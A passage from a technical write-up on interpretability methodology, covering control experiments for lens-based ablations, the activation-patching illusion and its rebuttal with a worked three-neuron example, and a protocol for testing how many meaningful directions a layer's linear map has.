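| Norm-matched ablations | Any change of this size would do | Removing lens directions sharply reduced descriptions of experience; the controls left them near normal |
| Random heads from the same layers | Losing any heads would do | 67% of top lens tokens survived removal of the copying heads, 86% survived removal of random ones |
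| Shuffled token positions | Some words always rank high | Top words persisted across nearby positions in the middle layers, but hardly more than chance in the early ones |

Removing the copying heads also reduced how often the model reported a concept planted in its activations, from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads didn't reduce it.

The rotated control doesn't rule out heads that copy high-variance directions in general. Rotation also moves the vectors away from the directions in which activations vary most, so such heads would copy the originals more strongly than the rotated vectors. Comparisons with autoencoder features partly address this problem, because those features also come from the model's activations. No heads copied the features unrelated to the lens vectors nearly as distinctively.

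Norm-matching has a similar weakness, since many directions have little effect on later layers. The best control is a change of the same size along a vector of the same kind. In one experiment, a sentence implied a country and the model had to name a different one. Removing the implied country's lens vector in the first part of the workspace layers made the model fail about five times as often, while an equally large change along another country's vector increased failures only slightly.

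None of these controls can show whether the lens's low-rank early layers are an artifact of averaging, because the rotated set is low-rank too. Fitting a lens to an untrained copy of the model would at least show how much low-rank structure the architecture and the averaging produce on their own.

### When an intervention creates the effect

Ablations and patches test whether the network uses a direction, which no amount of refitting can show. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input and replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. Patching along a unit vector $v$ changes only one component:

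$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v^\top h' - v^\top h\big)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the output can change as though the input had changed even when the model does not store the relevant information along $v$.

Their example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first neuron varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

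| Part patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the direction works perfectly, even though patching both of the neurons that make it up has no effect. The two inputs differ in the first neuron's activation, and the patch writes half of that difference into the second neuron, which no input activates.

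The first two neurons represent an MLP, and the third represents the skip connection around it. Real MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In the smallest GPT-2, the output matrix of each MLP maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 using unfinished sentences in which two people go to a shop and one hands something to the other, whose name the model has to supply. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. The illusion may also explain why editing one weight matrix can change a model's answer about a fact that seems to be stored elsewhere.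 The edit may open a dormant path instead of changing the stored fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". One of their arguments concerns the test that Makelov and colleagues use. The test removes the part of $v$ that the next matrix ignores and checks whether the effect survives. In the three-neuron network, the correct direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into an ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

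That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, which they say would increase the discrepancy. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this example, with or without the correction. In a real MLP, the output matrix responds to hundreds of directions, so the test is more informative.

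Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a faithful description of a representation may include such directions. They also question the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the MLP directions produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model itself solves 91.6% of them. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, and report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model.

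Part of the disagreement is about what a patch is supposed to show. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ controls the output, which is enough for steering. But it is wrong as an account of how the network copies its input, because the second neuron is zero on every input.

One check is to patch the whole component that contains the direction. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the first patch may be activating a dormant path. This isn't conclusive, because two parts of a component can cancel each other. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues validated by other means also had a larger effect than patching everything at its site. Another check is whether the patch produces values that ordinary inputs never do, like the 2 in the second neuron. Checking the size of the change isn't enough, because a patch along one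 direction is never larger than a patch of the whole activation.

Interventions can also miss real features. Other components may compensate when one is removed, so a small effect doesn't prove that a direction is unused.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose someone wants to claim that a layer's map has $k$ meaningful directions. The model has width 768, and the data are tokens from 2,000 Wikipedia articles. The numbers below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

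1. **Define the map.** Fit the layer's update, not its output, because the skip connection would otherwise dominate the result. Leave out the first token of each article, centre the data, and use least squares without a ridge penalty. If $A$ is the fitted map and $C$ the covariance of the inputs, analyse $M = C^{1/2}A$. Its singular values measure how much the predicted update varies on real activations, so poorly determined entries of $A$ count for little.

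2. **Check the precision.** Capture activations at the model's own precision and do everything afterwards in float64. Repeating the fit in float32 shouldn't change the count.

3. **Set the threshold from noise.** Split the articles into random halves and fit $A_1$ and $A_2$. The true map cancels in $C^{1/2}(A_1 - A_2)/2$, which leaves noise of the same size as the noise in the average of the two fits. Over 20 splits, the largest singular value of this difference is 0.08, and $M$ has 41 singular values above that.

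4. **Compare with null models.** Shuffling the updates among tokens and refitting should leave almost nothing above the threshold. An untrained copy of the model, analysed with the same articles and the same procedure, has 300 directions above its own threshold. If it also had about 41, the count would probably reflect the text or the architecture instead of training.

5. **Check stability.** Compare the output directions from the two halves. The first 30 have an overlap of 0.95, against 0.04 by chance. For all 41 the overlap falls to 0.80, so the last eleven add little that is reproducible. If the spectrum also has a gap after the thirtieth value, $k$ should be 30. Refitting on program code would show whether the same directions matter for other text.

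6. **Intervene.** Run the real layer, keep its update along the 30 directions, and replace the rest with its average. The loss rises by 0.05, compared with 0.70 when the average replaces the entire update. Keeping 30 random directions with matching covariance raises it by 0.30. Replacing only the 30 directions raises it by 0.60. Nobody trained these directions to have a large effect, so the patching illusion is less of a danger than with a learned direction.

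A large rise in loss at step 6 would mean that the layer does something important that the linear map misses, even if the map's 30 directions were very stable.

These steps support a claim about a 30-dimensional subspace. Claiming 30 separate concepts would require evidence for each direction. A careful statement of the result would be: "On Wikipedia text, the linear part of this layer's update has 30 reproducible directions above split-half noise, compared with 300 in an untrained copy. Keeping only these 30 directions preserves 93% of the layer's effect on the loss."
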